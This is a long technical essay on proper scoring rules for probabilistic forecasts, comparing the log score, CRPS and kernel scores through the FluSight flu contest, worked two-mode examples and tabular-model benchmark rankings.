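The FluSight contest run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had both remaining problems, a tolerance for near misses and a cap on losses. Teams forecast the timing and height of each flu season, and how common flu-like illness would be one to four weeks ahead. They divided the possible outcomes into bins and gave each bin a probability.

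The organisers wanted to reward forecasts that were close enough to be useful, so they used a "multibin" log score, which added the probabilities of the correct bin and its neighbours before taking the logarithm. For timing, the neighbours were one week on either side. *Dynamic Bayesian Influenza Forecasting in the United States with Hierarchical Discrepancy* (2017) gives the example of a team that put 10, 30 and 20 per cent on weeks 19, 20 and 21. If the peak came in week 20, the team's loss would be −ln 0.6, or 0.51.

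*An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2019) shows why the multibin score is improper. Apart from a constant, it is the ordinary log score of a blurred forecast, in which each bin's probability is the average over itself and its neighbours. Because the ordinary log score is proper, a team expects its best score when the blurred forecast matches its belief, so it has to submit a forecast sharper than that belief.

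Suppose a team thinks the peak is equally likely to come in week 3, 4 or 5. If it reports this honestly, its expected loss is 0.270. If it claims to be certain of week 4, its loss is zero whichever of the three weeks the peak comes in.

The linear score rewards forecasters for deleting modes, but under the multibin score the best misreport can also have more modes than the belief. In another of Bracher's examples, a team's belief has a single peak at week 4, with a probability of one-third there and one-sixth on each of weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6. The best submission puts half the probability on week 3, half on week 5 and nothing on week 4, which reduces the expected loss from 0.637 to 0.462.

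Bracher then took forecasts that a Los Alamos team had submitted for the 2016/17 season, treated each as the team's belief, and replaced it with the best misreport. At the national level, the average loss fell for all seven quantities in the contest. It fell from 0.30 to 0.19 for illness one week ahead and from 0.39 to 0.33 for the week the season began. Many of the altered forecasts were rows of spikes with gaps between them, which would be of little use to a health official. The test covered only one team and one season, but it scored forecasts against actual outcomes, so the gains did not depend on the team's beliefs being right.

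Bracher strongly doubted that anyone had gamed the multibin log score deliberately, but warned that teams could do so by accident if they tuned their models to it. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S.* confirms that its teams tuned their combined forecasts to this score. They had tuned most of their individual models to the ordinary log score, and had not altered any forecasts to exploit the multibin version. The tuning probably caused little distortion, because combining existing forecasts leaves little room to create spikes.

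From the 2019/20 season, the CDC counted only the correct bin, a change that *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes to Bracher's work and the response to it. This removed the blurring, but the contest still capped the loss on any forecast at 10, according to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*. The contest had always had this cap, because a single forecast with zero probability in the counted bins would otherwise have given a team an infinite average loss. Bracher and colleagues note that a log score with this cap is no longer proper.

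This is because the cap limits the loss when a bin given zero probability turns out to be correct. Suppose a forecaster believes that a bin has a small probability p. Reporting zero adds 10p to the expected loss. Reporting p honestly adds −p ln p for the times when the bin is correct, plus about p because the other bins receive slightly less probability. Zero is therefore the better report whenever p is below e⁻⁹, or about 1 in 8,100. Such small probabilities can add up across bins. If a mode holds 1 per cent of the probability and is spread evenly over 100 bins, reporting it honestly adds 0.102 to the expected loss, while leaving it out adds 0.100. The CRPS needs no cap, because its loss stays finite even when the forecast gave the outcome zero probability.

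### What "honest" means

The defining inequality can be read in two ways. If F is what the forecaster believes, the inequality means that reporting F gives the forecaster the best expected score. If F is the process that produces the outcomes, it means that no forecast can beat F on average in the long run. Honesty concerns only the first reading. A developer who is convinced that the filter is sound should report a single mode near 10 successful attacks. That report is honest even if the filter turns out to be flawed and the score is terrible.

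A strictly proper score gives forecasters some reason to become better informed. An honest forecaster's expected loss, plotted against the stated probability, forms an arch, so learning something relevant lowers the loss they can expect. Under the Brier score, a forecaster at 50 per cent expects to lose 0.25. If an inspection would move that forecaster to either 10 or 90 per cent, the expected loss falls to 0.09. Whether that reduction justifies the inspection depends on how much money or effort the inspection takes.

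The incentive to be honest is also weak when the reported forecast is close to what the forecaster believes. A forecaster who believes 70 per cent and reports 72 increases the expected log loss by only 0.001, so even a slight outside reason to shade the forecast could outweigh the score. The theory further assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the outcome, which may not hold when AI systems act on the world they forecast.

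### Why a prize for first place breaks the incentive

A forecaster can worsen their expected score while improving their chance of having the best score. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 70 per cent but says 90 per cent should expect a worse average score than an honest rival with the same belief, but should also expect to beat that rival on the 70 per cent of days when it rains.

Separate modes strengthen the incentive to misreport. Suppose ten contestants all believe forecast A and compete for one prize on a single outcome, with ties broken at random. If all ten report A, each has a 10 per cent chance of winning. A contestant who instead reports only the bell at 3 wins whenever the coin lands tails, which is a 50 per cent chance. This holds under both the log score and the CRPS, although the contestant's expected score is much worse under either. If a second contestant reports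 only the bell at −3, the eight honest ones have almost no chance.

Holding the contest over many outcomes makes a reckless strategy less likely to win, but it doesn't guarantee honesty. A contestant who is ahead before the last outcome and can guess the nearest rival's forecast can stay ahead of that rival by submitting the same one, whatever their own belief.

Organisers can avoid the problem by paying every contestant at a fixed rate for their own score, whatever the others do. Contestants who care only about their expected payment then have the same reason to be honest as they would without rivals.

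## How strongly do the log score and CRPS react to wrong modes?

Strict propriety guarantees that forecast A has a better expected score than forecast B when A is true, but the difference could be tiny, such as one part in a million. Pic and colleagues warn that a strictly proper score may not discriminate well between forecasts. Baattrup and colleagues recommend the CRPS for problems with several modes, partly because a strictly proper score must penalise a forecast that collapses them into one. However, the CRPS sometimes penalises such a forecast only slightly.

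### The coin example, step by step

The distance form of the CRPS is the easiest to compute for the coin example, because each distance in it is the absolute value of a normal variable Z, or a mixture of such values. If Z has mean m and standard deviation s, then

average of |Z| = s√(2/π) · exp(−m²/2s²) + m(1 − 2Φ(−m/s))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If m is 0, the average is about 0.798s. If m is many standard deviations above 0, the average is almost exactly m.

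Two draws from forecast A come from the same bell half the time. Their difference then has mean 0 and variance 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so they are 0.564 apart on average. Otherwise they come from different bells and are 6 apart on average, which makes the overall average 3.282. The outcome is also a draw from A, so its average distance from a draw is 3.282 too, and the expected CRPS is 3.282 − ½ × 3.282 = 1.641.

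For forecast B, the difference between a draw and the outcome has mean 3 or −3 and variance 9.25 + 0.25 = 9.5, so the formula gives an average distance of 3.540. Two draws from B are 3.432 apart on average. Subtracting half of that gives an expected CRPS of 3.540 − 1.716 = 1.824. For forecast C, the expected CRPS is the expected absolute error, 3.000.

The expected log score of A is 1.419 nats and B's is 2.531. The gap of 1.112 is the natural logarithm of 3.04, so the geometric mean of the density at the outcomes is about three times as high under A as under B. Forecast C has no density, but it is the limit of ever-narrower bell curves centered at 0, whose expected log scores grow without bound.

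The table adds three forecasts. One puts both bells in the right places but makes them twice as wide, one gives them weights of 90 and 10 per cent, and one leaves out the bell at −3.

| Forecast, when A is true | Expected CRPS | CRPS gap | Expected log score | Log score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.641 | 0 | 1.419 | 0 |
| Both bells, twice as wide | 1.664 | 0.023 | 1.737 | 0.318 |
| B | 1.824 | 0.183 | 2.531 | 1.112 |
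| Both bells, weighted 90:10 | 2.511 | 0.870 | 1.930 | 0.511 |
| Only the bell at 3 | 3.000 | 1.359 | 36.7 | 35.3 |
| C | 3.000 | 1.359 | infinite | infinite |

B misses both true modes, yet its expected CRPS is only 11 per cent worse than A's. The 90:10 forecast has both modes in the right places, but its CRPS gap from A is almost five times as large as B's. Under the log score, the 90:10 forecast does better than B. More generally, B has a better expected CRPS than any forecast whose two bells have weights more uneven than about 68:32. For B to have the better expected log score, the weights would have to be more uneven than 97:3.

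The CRPS also gives the same expected score to C and to the forecast with only the bell at 3, even though C is never right and the other forecast is exactly right half the time and badly wrong the other half.

If the bell at 3 is the truth and A is the forecast, the forecast has an extra mode. The CRPS gap is again 1.359, because swapping the truth and the forecast does not change it. The log score gap drops from 35.3 to ln 2, or about 0.69, because the forecast still puts half its probability in the right place. The CRPS therefore penalises a missing mode and an extra one equally, while the log score penalises the missing one far more. How much more depends on how quickly the forecast's density falls away from its peaks, and a normal density falls very quickly.

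### Why the CRPS discounts fine detail

The cumulative distribution of A is flat at 0.5 between its peaks, while B's rises steadily over the same range. The two never differ by more than 0.24, and the CRPS gap depends on the square of that difference, which is even smaller.

Suppose a forecast's density differs from the true density by a small ripple, c·cos(tx), where a larger t puts the crests closer together. The cumulative distributions then differ by the integral of the ripple, (c/t)·sin(tx), which shrinks as t grows because the next trough cancels each crest sooner. The CRPS penalty comes from squaring this difference, so it is proportional to c²/t². Halving the distance between crests therefore cuts the penalty to a quarter, even if the crests are just as high.

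Any difference between two distributions is a sum of such ripples. The characteristic function φ(t) records how much of each frequency a distribution contains, and is defined as the average of exp(itY), where Y is the outcome and i is the square root of −1. Parseval's identity, which relates the total square of a function to the total square of its frequencies, then gives

CRPS gap = (1/2π) ∫ |φF(t) − φG(t)|² / t² dt

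where F is the truth and G the forecast. The weights on two bells 6 units apart are coarse features, with low frequencies. The width of each bell is a finer one. Doubling both widths costs only 0.023 under the CRPS, less than half the 0.054 that it costs to weight the bells 60:40. Under the log score, doubling the widths costs 0.318 and the 60:40 weighting costs 0.020.

In an extreme case, the truth is a comb of k equally likely spikes, spaced evenly over the range from 0 to 1 and almost as narrow as points. The forecast is uniform, so it has no modes. Its cumulative distribution is a straight line, while the true one climbs in k steps of height 1/k. The difference between them varies evenly between −1/(2k) and 1/(2k). The CRPS gap is the average square of this difference, 1/(12k²).

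The true distribution's expected CRPS is (k² − 1)/(6k²), which approaches 1/6 as k grows. The gap falls from 17 per cent of that score with two spikes to 0.5 per cent with ten, even though the forecast then misses ten modes instead of two.

For the log score, the spikes need some width. Suppose together they fill a tenth of the range. The true density inside each spike is then 10 and the forecast's is 1, so every outcome costs the forecast an extra ln 10, or 2.3 nats, however many spikes there are. (Giving the spikes this width lowers the CRPS gap by about a fifth, to 13 per cent of the truth's score for two spikes and 0.4 per cent for ten.)

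The low weight CRPS gives to fine structure matters most when a forecast gets the fine structure right but something coarse slightly wrong. Suppose a forecaster knows exactly where all ten spikes are but gives the five on the left 55 per cent of the probability instead of 50. For point-like spikes, this forecaster's CRPS gap is 0.00085, while the uniform forecast's is 0.00083. CRPS therefore penalizes a five-point error in the left-right split slightly more than ignoring the spikes altogether. Under the log score, the penalty is 0.005 nats for the same error and 2.3 nats for ignoring the spikes.

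The CRPS still reacts to large, well-separated modes. In the filter example, suppose the number of successful attacks is either exactly 10 or exactly 900, with even odds. The honest forecast has an expected CRPS of 222.5 attacks. A forecast that leaves out the flaw has an expected CRPS of 445, twice as high.

### Scores that give fine structure more weight

The CRPS belongs to a large family called kernel scores, each of which uses its own measure of how different two values are. The CRPS uses the distance |x − y|. Waghmare and Ziegel show that if the measure depends only on x − y, the score gap is a weighted sum of the squared differences at each frequency, apart from a possible extra term for the mean. The choice of measure determines the weights.

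The energy score with exponent β has weights that fall as 1/|t|^(1+β). The CRPS is the case β = 1, where the comb's gap shrinks roughly as 1/k². Lowering β to 0.5 slows this to roughly 1/k^1.5, but the gap still shrinks quickly as k grows.

A Gaussian kernel gives more control because its width, ℓ, can be chosen. It measures the difference between two values as 1 − exp(−(x − y)²/2ℓ²), so values much closer than ℓ count as nearly the same, and values much further apart than ℓ count as about equally different. It gives roughly even weight to frequencies well below 1/ℓ and almost none to those well above it. For the comb with ten spikes 0.1 apart, a width of 0.02 produces a gap of 5.5 per cent of the truth's own score, about eleven times the CRPS figure. A width of 0.2 produces a gap of less than 0.01 per cent. A narrow kernel therefore helps only if someone knows roughly how fine the important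 structure is, and it penalises large and enormous misses almost equally.

The quadratic score, which extends the Brier score to densities, gives every frequency the same weight. If g is the forecast density, the score is

∫ g(x)² dx − 2g(y)

and its gap is the squared difference between the two densities, summed over all values. For combs whose spikes fill a tenth of the range, the gap is 9 for every k. In the coin example it is 0.181 for the 90:10 forecast, 0.214 for B and 0.282 for the forecast with only the bell at 3, the same order as under the log score. But a missing mode never costs much more than this, however far away it is, and the score cannot grade forecast C because it needs a density.

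Comparing the raw size of gaps under different scores is risky because some gaps depend on the units. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) shows that stretching both the forecast and the truth by the same factor multiplies the CRPS gap by that factor, divides the quadratic gap by it and leaves the log score gap unchanged. Switching from metres to centimetres would therefore make every CRPS gap a hundred times larger without making any forecast easier to tell from the truth.

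### How many outcomes does it take?

A tester estimates each forecast's expected score by averaging its scores over n outcomes, and these averages vary by chance. To tell whether the two forecasts' expected scores differ, the tester compares the mean difference between their scores with its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the difference on a single outcome divided by √n.

Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, use this comparison to test how reliable scores are. Their test declares the forecast worse than the truth if the average difference exceeds 1.645 standard errors, which happens by chance 5 per cent of the time when there is no real difference. To pass that threshold 80 per cent of the time, the expected difference has to be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. The number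 of outcomes needed is therefore

n = 2.487² × (standard deviation / mean)²

To compare A with B under the log score, let z be how far the outcome lies outwards from the centre of its own bell, in standard deviations. The difference between the two log densities is 1.599 + 0.162z − 0.486z². Its mean is 1.112 and its variance is 0.162² + 2 × 0.486², so its standard deviation is about 0.707. The formula gives n = 6.18 × (0.707/1.112)², or about 2.5.

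Under the CRPS, the mean difference is only 0.183, but the difference also varies much less from one outcome to the next. Numerical integration gives a standard deviation of 0.112, so n = 6.18 × (0.112/0.183)², or about 2.3. A tester therefore needs about three outcomes with either score. The formula assumes that averages are roughly normal, which is doubtful for so few outcomes. A tester who had to estimate the standard deviation from the same outcomes would need a few more. Still, neither score requires many, since B gets the better CRPS on only about 8 per cent of outcomes and the better log score on about 7 per cent.

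Errors in the weights are much harder to detect.

| Forecast tested, when A is true | Outcomes needed, log score | Outcomes needed, CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| B | 3 | 3 |
| Both bells, weighted 90:10 | 29 | 39 |
| Both bells, weighted 60:40 | 610 | 624 |

The 90:10 forecast has a much larger CRPS gap than B, but distinguishing it from A takes about thirteen times as many outcomes. It beats A whenever the outcome comes from the bell it weights more heavily, which is half the time, so its loss relative to A is large on average but varies widely between outcomes. Almost all the evidence about the weights is in how often outcomes come from each bell, and every score depends on that same count.

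A small gap is therefore not necessarily hard to detect. In the comb with point-like spikes, the true forecast has the better CRPS by exactly 1/(12k²) on every outcome, so in principle one outcome is enough to tell which forecast is better.

This depends on scoring both forecasts on the same outcomes. If a tester averaged A's scores over one set of outcomes and B's over another, the variation in the outcomes would no longer cancel. The tester would then need about 35 outcomes for each forecast with the CRPS, but still about three with the log score. A small CRPS gap between two systems is therefore weak evidence when different teams tested them on different data.

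The CRPS is much worse at detecting wrong modes when a forecast covers many variables. Marcotte and colleagues built a version of A against B with 16 to 4,096 variables. The truth was a mixture of two normal clusters, and the forecast was a single normal distribution with the same means, variances and correlations. They set the distance between clusters so that the log score would detect the error in 80 per cent of tests with 30 outcomes each. The CRPS, averaged over the variables, detected it in at most 9 per cent of tests, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance.

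This is probably because the two modes appear only when the variables are considered together. With 16 variables, the clusters are about 4.7 standard deviations apart along the line between them. In any one variable they are only 1.2 standard deviations apart, too close to form two peaks, and with 4,096 variables the distance within each variable falls to 0.07. The CRPS of each variable uses only that variable's own distribution. The energy score compares all the variables jointly but did hardly better, at 9 or 10 per cent.

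Marcotte and colleagues also tested a model of solar power plant output, which they treated as the truth. When they removed all dependence between its 9,864 variables, the log score detected the change every time, while the CRPS did no better than chance. The energy score also detected this change every time, so it can detect some joint errors even though it failed on the clusters.

They recommend using many more outcomes than forecasting papers usually do. The papers they reviewed used between 5 and 57 test periods for hundreds or thousands of variables. One popular electricity dataset has 5,790 time points, but researchers typically test on 7.

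### Errors that a score cannot tell apart

Two different wrong forecasts can have the same expected score, however many outcomes there are. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) shows that the CRPS gives the same expected score to forecasts whose cumulative distributions have the same total squared error. That is why C tied with the forecast that had only the bell at 3.

Machete mainly studies pairs of forecasts with opposite errors, where one forecast adds some amount to the true density at each value and the other subtracts the same amount. The CRPS and the quadratic score always rate the two forecasts equally. The log score rates the forecast with higher entropy (the more uncertain one) better. The spherical score, which divides the density at the outcome by the square root of the total squared density and reverses the sign, rates the more certain forecast better.

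The results for the log and spherical scores require three conditions. The errors at x and −x must be equal in size and opposite in sign, the error must never exceed the true density, and the true density at each point on one side of zero must be at least as high as at the mirror point on the other. If the true density is symmetric, the log score also ties.

Errors in the weights of two modes can meet these conditions. Suppose the bell at −3 has a 70 per cent chance and the bell at 3 has a 30 per cent chance. One forecaster gives them 90 and 10 per cent, and another gives them 50 per cent each, so both are wrong by 20 percentage points.

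| Score | Gap for 90:10 | Gap for 50:50 |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| Quadratic | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Log score | 0.154 | 0.082 |
| Spherical | 0.025 | 0.041 |

If the bell at 3 stands for a flaw in the filter, the log score penalises understating the chance of a flaw by 20 points nearly twice as much as overstating it by 20. The CRPS penalises both errors equally. The log score's asymmetry depends on which mode is smaller, not on which outcome is harmful. If the flaw had a 70 per cent chance, the log score would penalise overstating it more.

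Exactly opposite errors are rare in practice, and the result changes if "opposite" is defined differently. Buchweitz and colleagues compare a forecast that is too wide by some factor with one that is too narrow by the same factor. The CRPS no longer scores the two equally but favours the one that is too narrow, while the quadratic score favours the one that is too wide. The log score also favours the wider forecast for normal distributions, but not for every family of distributions.

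The same pattern holds for the bells in forecast A, which are far enough apart to behave almost separately. Doubling their width worsens the CRPS by 0.023, and halving it worsens the CRPS by 0.011. For the log score, doubling worsens it by 0.318 and halving by 0.807. If no model gets the width right, a developer who selects models by CRPS will therefore tend to choose peaks that are too narrow, while one who selects by log score will tend to choose peaks that are too wide.

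### When there are only samples

Every forecast so far has had an exact formula. Many AI systems instead produce a set of random draws, and some scores are better suited to draws than others.

The CRPS can use the draws directly by giving each of m draws probability 1/m. This makes the cumulative distribution slightly noisy at every threshold, and the noise raises the expected CRPS by the forecast's own expected score divided by m. For A, the increase is 1.641/m, or 0.205 with eight draws. This is more than the gap of 0.183 between A and B, so eight draws from the true distribution score worse on average than the exact formula for B. For the comb with ten spikes, the true distribution needs about 200 draws to score better than an exact uniform forecast.

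Waghmare and Ziegel give a version of the calculation that removes this bias by averaging only the distances between different draws, leaving out the zero distance between each draw and itself. The result is right on average, but it still varies between sets of draws, and that variation can hide a gap as small as the comb's.

The log score needs a density, which a list of separate values doesn't have. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) describes a software package that estimates one with kernel density estimation. This method replaces each value with a small bell curve and averages the curves. The user has to choose the width of the curves, known as the bandwidth. Too small a bandwidth produces a spurious peak at every value, while too large a bandwidth spreads out real peaks and eventually merges them.

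A common rule of thumb sets the bandwidth at 1.06 times the standard deviation of the draws, divided by the fifth root of their number. The rule suits data with a single normal peak. For 100 draws from A, it gives a bandwidth of about 1.28, more than twice the standard deviation of each true bell. The estimated bells have a standard deviation of about 1.38 instead of 0.5. This smoothing alone worsens the log score by about 0.58 nats, so a system that draws from exactly the right distribution loses over half its advantage over B. With 10,000 draws, the loss falls to about 0.10 nats.

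A narrower bandwidth would help here, but choosing one well requires some idea of how narrow the modes are. In *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016) studied when a score computed from draws approaches the score of the underlying forecast as the number of draws grows. They needed only minimal assumptions for the CRPS but fairly strict ones for the log score. They also note that many researchers fit a normal distribution to the draws. Fitting one to draws from forecast A produces forecast B.

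Krüger and colleagues favour another method where possible. Some models draw in two stages, first choosing settings at random and then drawing a value from a distribution that depends on them. If the formula for that distribution is known, one can average the distributions and ignore the drawn values. In the coin example, this means recording which bell each toss selects and averaging the exact bells. With 100 tosses, the only error is in the weights, and it worsens the log score by about 0.005 nats on average. But the method requires access to the model's internal steps, so someone who sees only the answers cannot use it.

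## Which score should be trusted when every forecast is imperfect?

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the true distribution has the best expected score, but in practice nobody submits it. People have to choose between imperfect forecasts, and different strictly proper rules can rank them differently.

### Two scores, two winners

Forecast D, the 90:10 forecast, has the same two bells as A but puts 90 per cent of the probability on the one at −3. When A is true, B has a better expected CRPS than D, but D has a better expected log score.

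Between the bells, D's cumulative distribution is 0.9 and A's is 0.5, a squared difference of 0.16. Multiplying this by an effective width of 5.44 (the 6 units between the centres, less an allowance for the width of the bells) gives D a CRPS gap of 0.87. B's cumulative distribution stays closer to A's, so B's gap is much smaller.

The log score depends only on the forecast's density at the outcome. If the outcome is 3, that density is 0.080 under D and 0.081 under B. If the outcome is −3, it is 0.718 under D, about nine times as high as under B. D therefore scores about as well as B half the time and much better the other half.

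The disagreement comes from the CRPS's use of cumulative distributions, not from the squaring. The continuous ranked logarithmic score also uses cumulative distributions but takes a logarithm at each threshold instead of a square. Its gaps are about 0.7 for B and 2.8 for D, so it agrees with the CRPS.

Which forecast is more useful depends on the decision. The earlier precaution costs 20 and prevents a harm that would cost 100. If harm occurs when the outcome exceeds 2, B's users rightly take the precaution. Under D, the chance of harm is only 10 per cent, too low to justify the precaution, so D's users do nothing and lose 49 on average instead of 20. But if harm occurs when the outcome falls between −1.5 and 1.5, where A has almost no probability, D's users rightly do nothing, while B's users waste 20 on the precaution.

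### The objection to the CRPS

A forecast gets its best CRPS when the outcome falls at the forecast's median, even if the forecast gave that value almost no probability. In the distance form of the CRPS, the only term that depends on the outcome is the average distance between the outcome and a draw from the forecast, which is smallest at the median.

Forecast A has a CRPS of 1.36 if the outcome is 0, in the middle of the gap, and 1.56 if the outcome is 3, at the top of a peak. Its log score is 18.2 at 0 and 0.92 at 3.

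Smith, Suckling and colleagues (2015), in *Towards improving the framework for probabilistic forecast evaluation*, illustrated this problem with a forecast that has equal peaks at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. It could represent strong winds from either the east or the west. The density is about 1,500 times as high at a peak as at 0, yet the forecast gets its best CRPS when the outcome is 0. If the peaks are weighted 45 and 55 per cent, the best-scoring outcome moves to 0.667, still well short of the peak at 1. They advised that the CRPS be "interpreted with great caution, if used at all".

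Du, who co-wrote that paper, developed the objection further in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020), which compares two forecasts with the same two-peaked shape, one centred at 0 and the other near 1. The gap between each forecast's peaks lies under a peak of the other forecast. When the outcome is near 0, the forecast centred at 0 gets the better CRPS, even though it gave that outcome essentially no probability and the other forecast gave it a lot. The same happens near 1, with the roles reversed.

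In the coin example, shifting forecast A to the right by 3 puts its peaks at 0 and 6. If the outcome is 0, the shifted forecast has a worse CRPS than the original (1.56 versus 1.36), even though its density at 0 is over 30 million times as high.

Du calls a score "implausible" if, for every number r above 1, one forecast can give the outcome r times the density another forecast gives it and still get the worse score. This can't happen with the log score, because multiplying the density by r always improves the score by ln r. Du shows that the CRPS, the quadratic score and the spherical score are all implausible, along with the families they belong to.

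The quadratic score fails in a different way from the CRPS. In one of Du's examples, the first forecast has mean −3 and standard deviation 0.5, and the second has mean 3 and standard deviation 1. An outcome of −4 is only 1 unit from the first mean and has about 12 billion times the density under the first forecast. The quadratic score still favours the second, because it penalises narrow peaks whatever the outcome. The CRPS correctly favours the first, with a score of 0.73 against 6.44 for the second (lower is better).

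### How serious is it?

One reply is that these examples concern single outcomes, while propriety concerns averages. If A is true, outcomes near 0 almost never occur, so A gains nothing from scoring well on them. If outcomes kept falling near 0, the CRPS would show A's error as soon as someone submitted a better forecast. For example, if outcomes followed a single bell at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, forecasting that bell would have an expected CRPS of 0.28, against 1.36 for A.

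This shows that the CRPS doesn't reward dishonesty, but it doesn't settle how to rank two wrong forecasts. Suppose the truth is that single bell at 0, and the tester must choose between A and the shifted version of A. A still has the better CRPS on average, 1.36 against 1.64, and collecting more outcomes doesn't change that average ranking. But A's expected log score is far worse, at about 14.6 against 1.4 for the shifted version. Du makes a similar point about tuning. If a developer can move only the centre of a two-peaked forecast and outcomes fall at 0, choosing the centre by CRPS puts the gap between the peaks exactly where the outcomes are.

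Another reply is that closeness often matters. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 attacks on the chatbot get through. Two forecasters each gave 900 a probability of 0.1 per cent, but one put the rest on 880 and the other put it on 10. Both get a log score of 6.9, although the first forecast would have been almost as useful as a perfect one. The CRPS is about 20 for the first and 888 for the second.

Du disputes the common claim that the CRPS rewards putting high probability near the outcome. The shifted forecast put half its probability close to the outcome of 0 and A put almost none there, yet A had the better CRPS. The claim goes back to a 1970 paper by Staël von Holstein, who acknowledged that his definition of a more distant forecast was restrictive. The CRPS always improves when probability moves towards the outcome without passing it. But if one forecast has some probability nearer the outcome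 than the other forecast and some further away, the further part can offset the nearer part. Draws from A are all about 3 units from 0, while half the draws from the shifted forecast are close to 0 and half are about 6 units away. The average distances are nearly equal, so the two forecasts get similar scores.

That verdict is reasonable for someone whose losses grow in proportion to the distance between forecast and outcome, but poor for someone who needs to know which outcomes are possible. The objection therefore seems strong when a forecast is meant to identify separate modes, and weak when being off by 3 every time is about as bad as being off by 6 half the time.

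If closeness matters only because measurements are imprecise, Du suggests another solution, which is to combine the forecast with the distribution of measurement error and then apply the log score to the recorded value. Unlike in the flu contest, blurring the forecast is honest here, because measurement error blurs the recorded outcome too.

### What the log score costs

The log score is infinite if an outcome occurs that the forecast ruled out. The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that this makes wrongly giving something zero probability an unforgivable sin. Smith and colleagues report that one of them, who works in insurance, considers the severity desirable because extreme model failures have been a major cause of distress in financial services. Du adds that an insurer who believed an event had zero probability would have to insure against it for free.

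Forecasters can avoid infinite losses by never giving zero probability to anything possible, but the log score then depends heavily on how small a probability they choose. When A is true, a forecast with only the bell at 3 has a log score gap of 35.3 nats. Giving the bell at −3 a weight of one in a million reduces the gap to 6.2, and a weight of 1 per cent reduces it to 1.6. The 1 per cent weight reduces the CRPS gap only from 1.36 to 1.30. The log score's sensitivity is useful if the forecaster has a real reason to think the second mode has a 1 per cent chance. If a developer adds 1 per cent everywhere as a routine safeguard, the log score partly reflects the safeguard.

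The log score's other cost is its need for a density, which testers have to estimate when a system gives only samples or quantiles.

### Changing the scale

People can often express the same outcome in several ways. For example, a wind farm's operator may care about power, which grows with the cube of wind speed. A forecast of one is also a forecast of the other, so we might hope that the better forecast of wind speed is also the better forecast of power.

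Converting the outcome to a new scale doesn't change the difference between two forecasts' log scores. The conversion divides each forecast's density by the rate at which the new quantity changes with the old one. At any given outcome, that rate is the same for both forecasts, so it cancels when one log score is subtracted from the other. This holds for any smooth conversion that never maps two different values to the same value.

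The CRPS depends on distances, and converting wind speed to power stretches those distances unevenly. Du gives a pair of two-peaked forecasts whose order under the CRPS switches at an observed wind speed of 11.5. Cubing the speeds before scoring moves the switch to about 11.9. Between those two speeds, the forecast that scores better on wind speed scores worse on power.

The reversal can also occur in expected scores. Suppose each outcome in the coin example is the base-10 logarithm of a company's loss in thousands of dollars. The bell at −3 then represents losses of about $1, and the bell at 3 losses of about $1 million.

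| Gap when A is true | B | D |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS, logarithm of the loss | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| CRPS, loss in dollars | about 33 million | about 129,000 |
| Log score, either scale | 1.11 | 0.51 |

B has the best CRPS when losses are measured on the logarithmic scale, but D has the best by a wide margin when they are measured in dollars. B gives a 2.4 per cent chance to losses above a billion dollars, which are practically impossible under A. That error spans a few units on the logarithmic scale but a vast range in dollars.

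Du sees such reversals as a reason to doubt the CRPS. Another view is that they correctly reflect a change in what counts as a large error, since a company that pays in dollars should score in dollars. But a tester who uses the CRPS has to choose the scale deliberately, and benchmark designers who keep each dataset in its original units have made that choice without considering any user.

### How much do rankings change in practice?

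*Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* (Merkle and Steyvers, 2013) compared ten people who answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions about world events. The correlation between their Brier score ranks and log score ranks was only 0.15. One person came third on the Brier score but last on the log score, because they tended to give extreme probabilities and some were badly wrong. The person who came first on the log score was fourth on the Brier score.

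Du's objection can't explain this. When there are only two possible outcomes, the probability given to the one that occurred determines the whole forecast, so every strictly proper score ranks two forecasts on a single question the same way. The scores differ in how much one bad miss counts in the average. If an event happens, forecasts of 1 per cent and 20 per cent have Brier scores of 0.98 and 0.64, and log scores of 4.6 and 1.6.

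A correlation of 0.15 from ten people is a very rough estimate, and Merkle and Steyvers warn that larger groups might show less change. Earlier researchers had generally found that popular scores ranked people similarly.

There is much more evidence on AI models that predict a number from a row of a table. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) tested 51 such models on 101 datasets, with results as of 8 September 2026. It ranked the models on each dataset and averaged the ranks, so a lower average is better. TabICLv2, a rival of TabPFN, gives its forecasts as quantiles instead of histograms. The 90 per cent interval score rewards narrow central intervals and penalises outcomes that fall outside them.

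| Model | RMSE | CRPS | 90% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE Tabular | 8.6 | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| TabPFN v3 | 9.9 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| TabICLv2 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| TabPFN v2.6 | 18.1 | 22.9 | 22.8 |
| Real-TabPFN v2.5 | 19.3 | 18.2 | 17.8 |
| Forest diffusion flow | 35.5 | 41.4 | 45.8 |
| Mixture density network | 42.2 | 41.3 | 37.7 |

The top two models are the same on all three measures. Below them, TabPFN v2.6 beats the older Real-TabPFN v2.5 on RMSE but does worse on CRPS and the interval score, which both measure the forecast distribution. The flow model is well ahead of the mixture density network on RMSE, level with it on CRPS and well behind on the interval score. TabICLv2 does better on the interval score than on RMSE, perhaps because its developers trained it on many quantiles at once. Adding a conformal method, which adjusts forecasts using past errors, worsened TabICLv2's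 mean rank from 15.9 to 23.2 on RMSE and from 14.1 to 32.0 on CRPS.

In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell and colleagues found that density scores agreed more closely with each other than with the CRPS and other energy scores. ScoringBench applies density scores to models that don't produce histograms by smoothing their cumulative distributions and dividing them into bins of equal width, so rankings based on these scores also depend on the smoothing.

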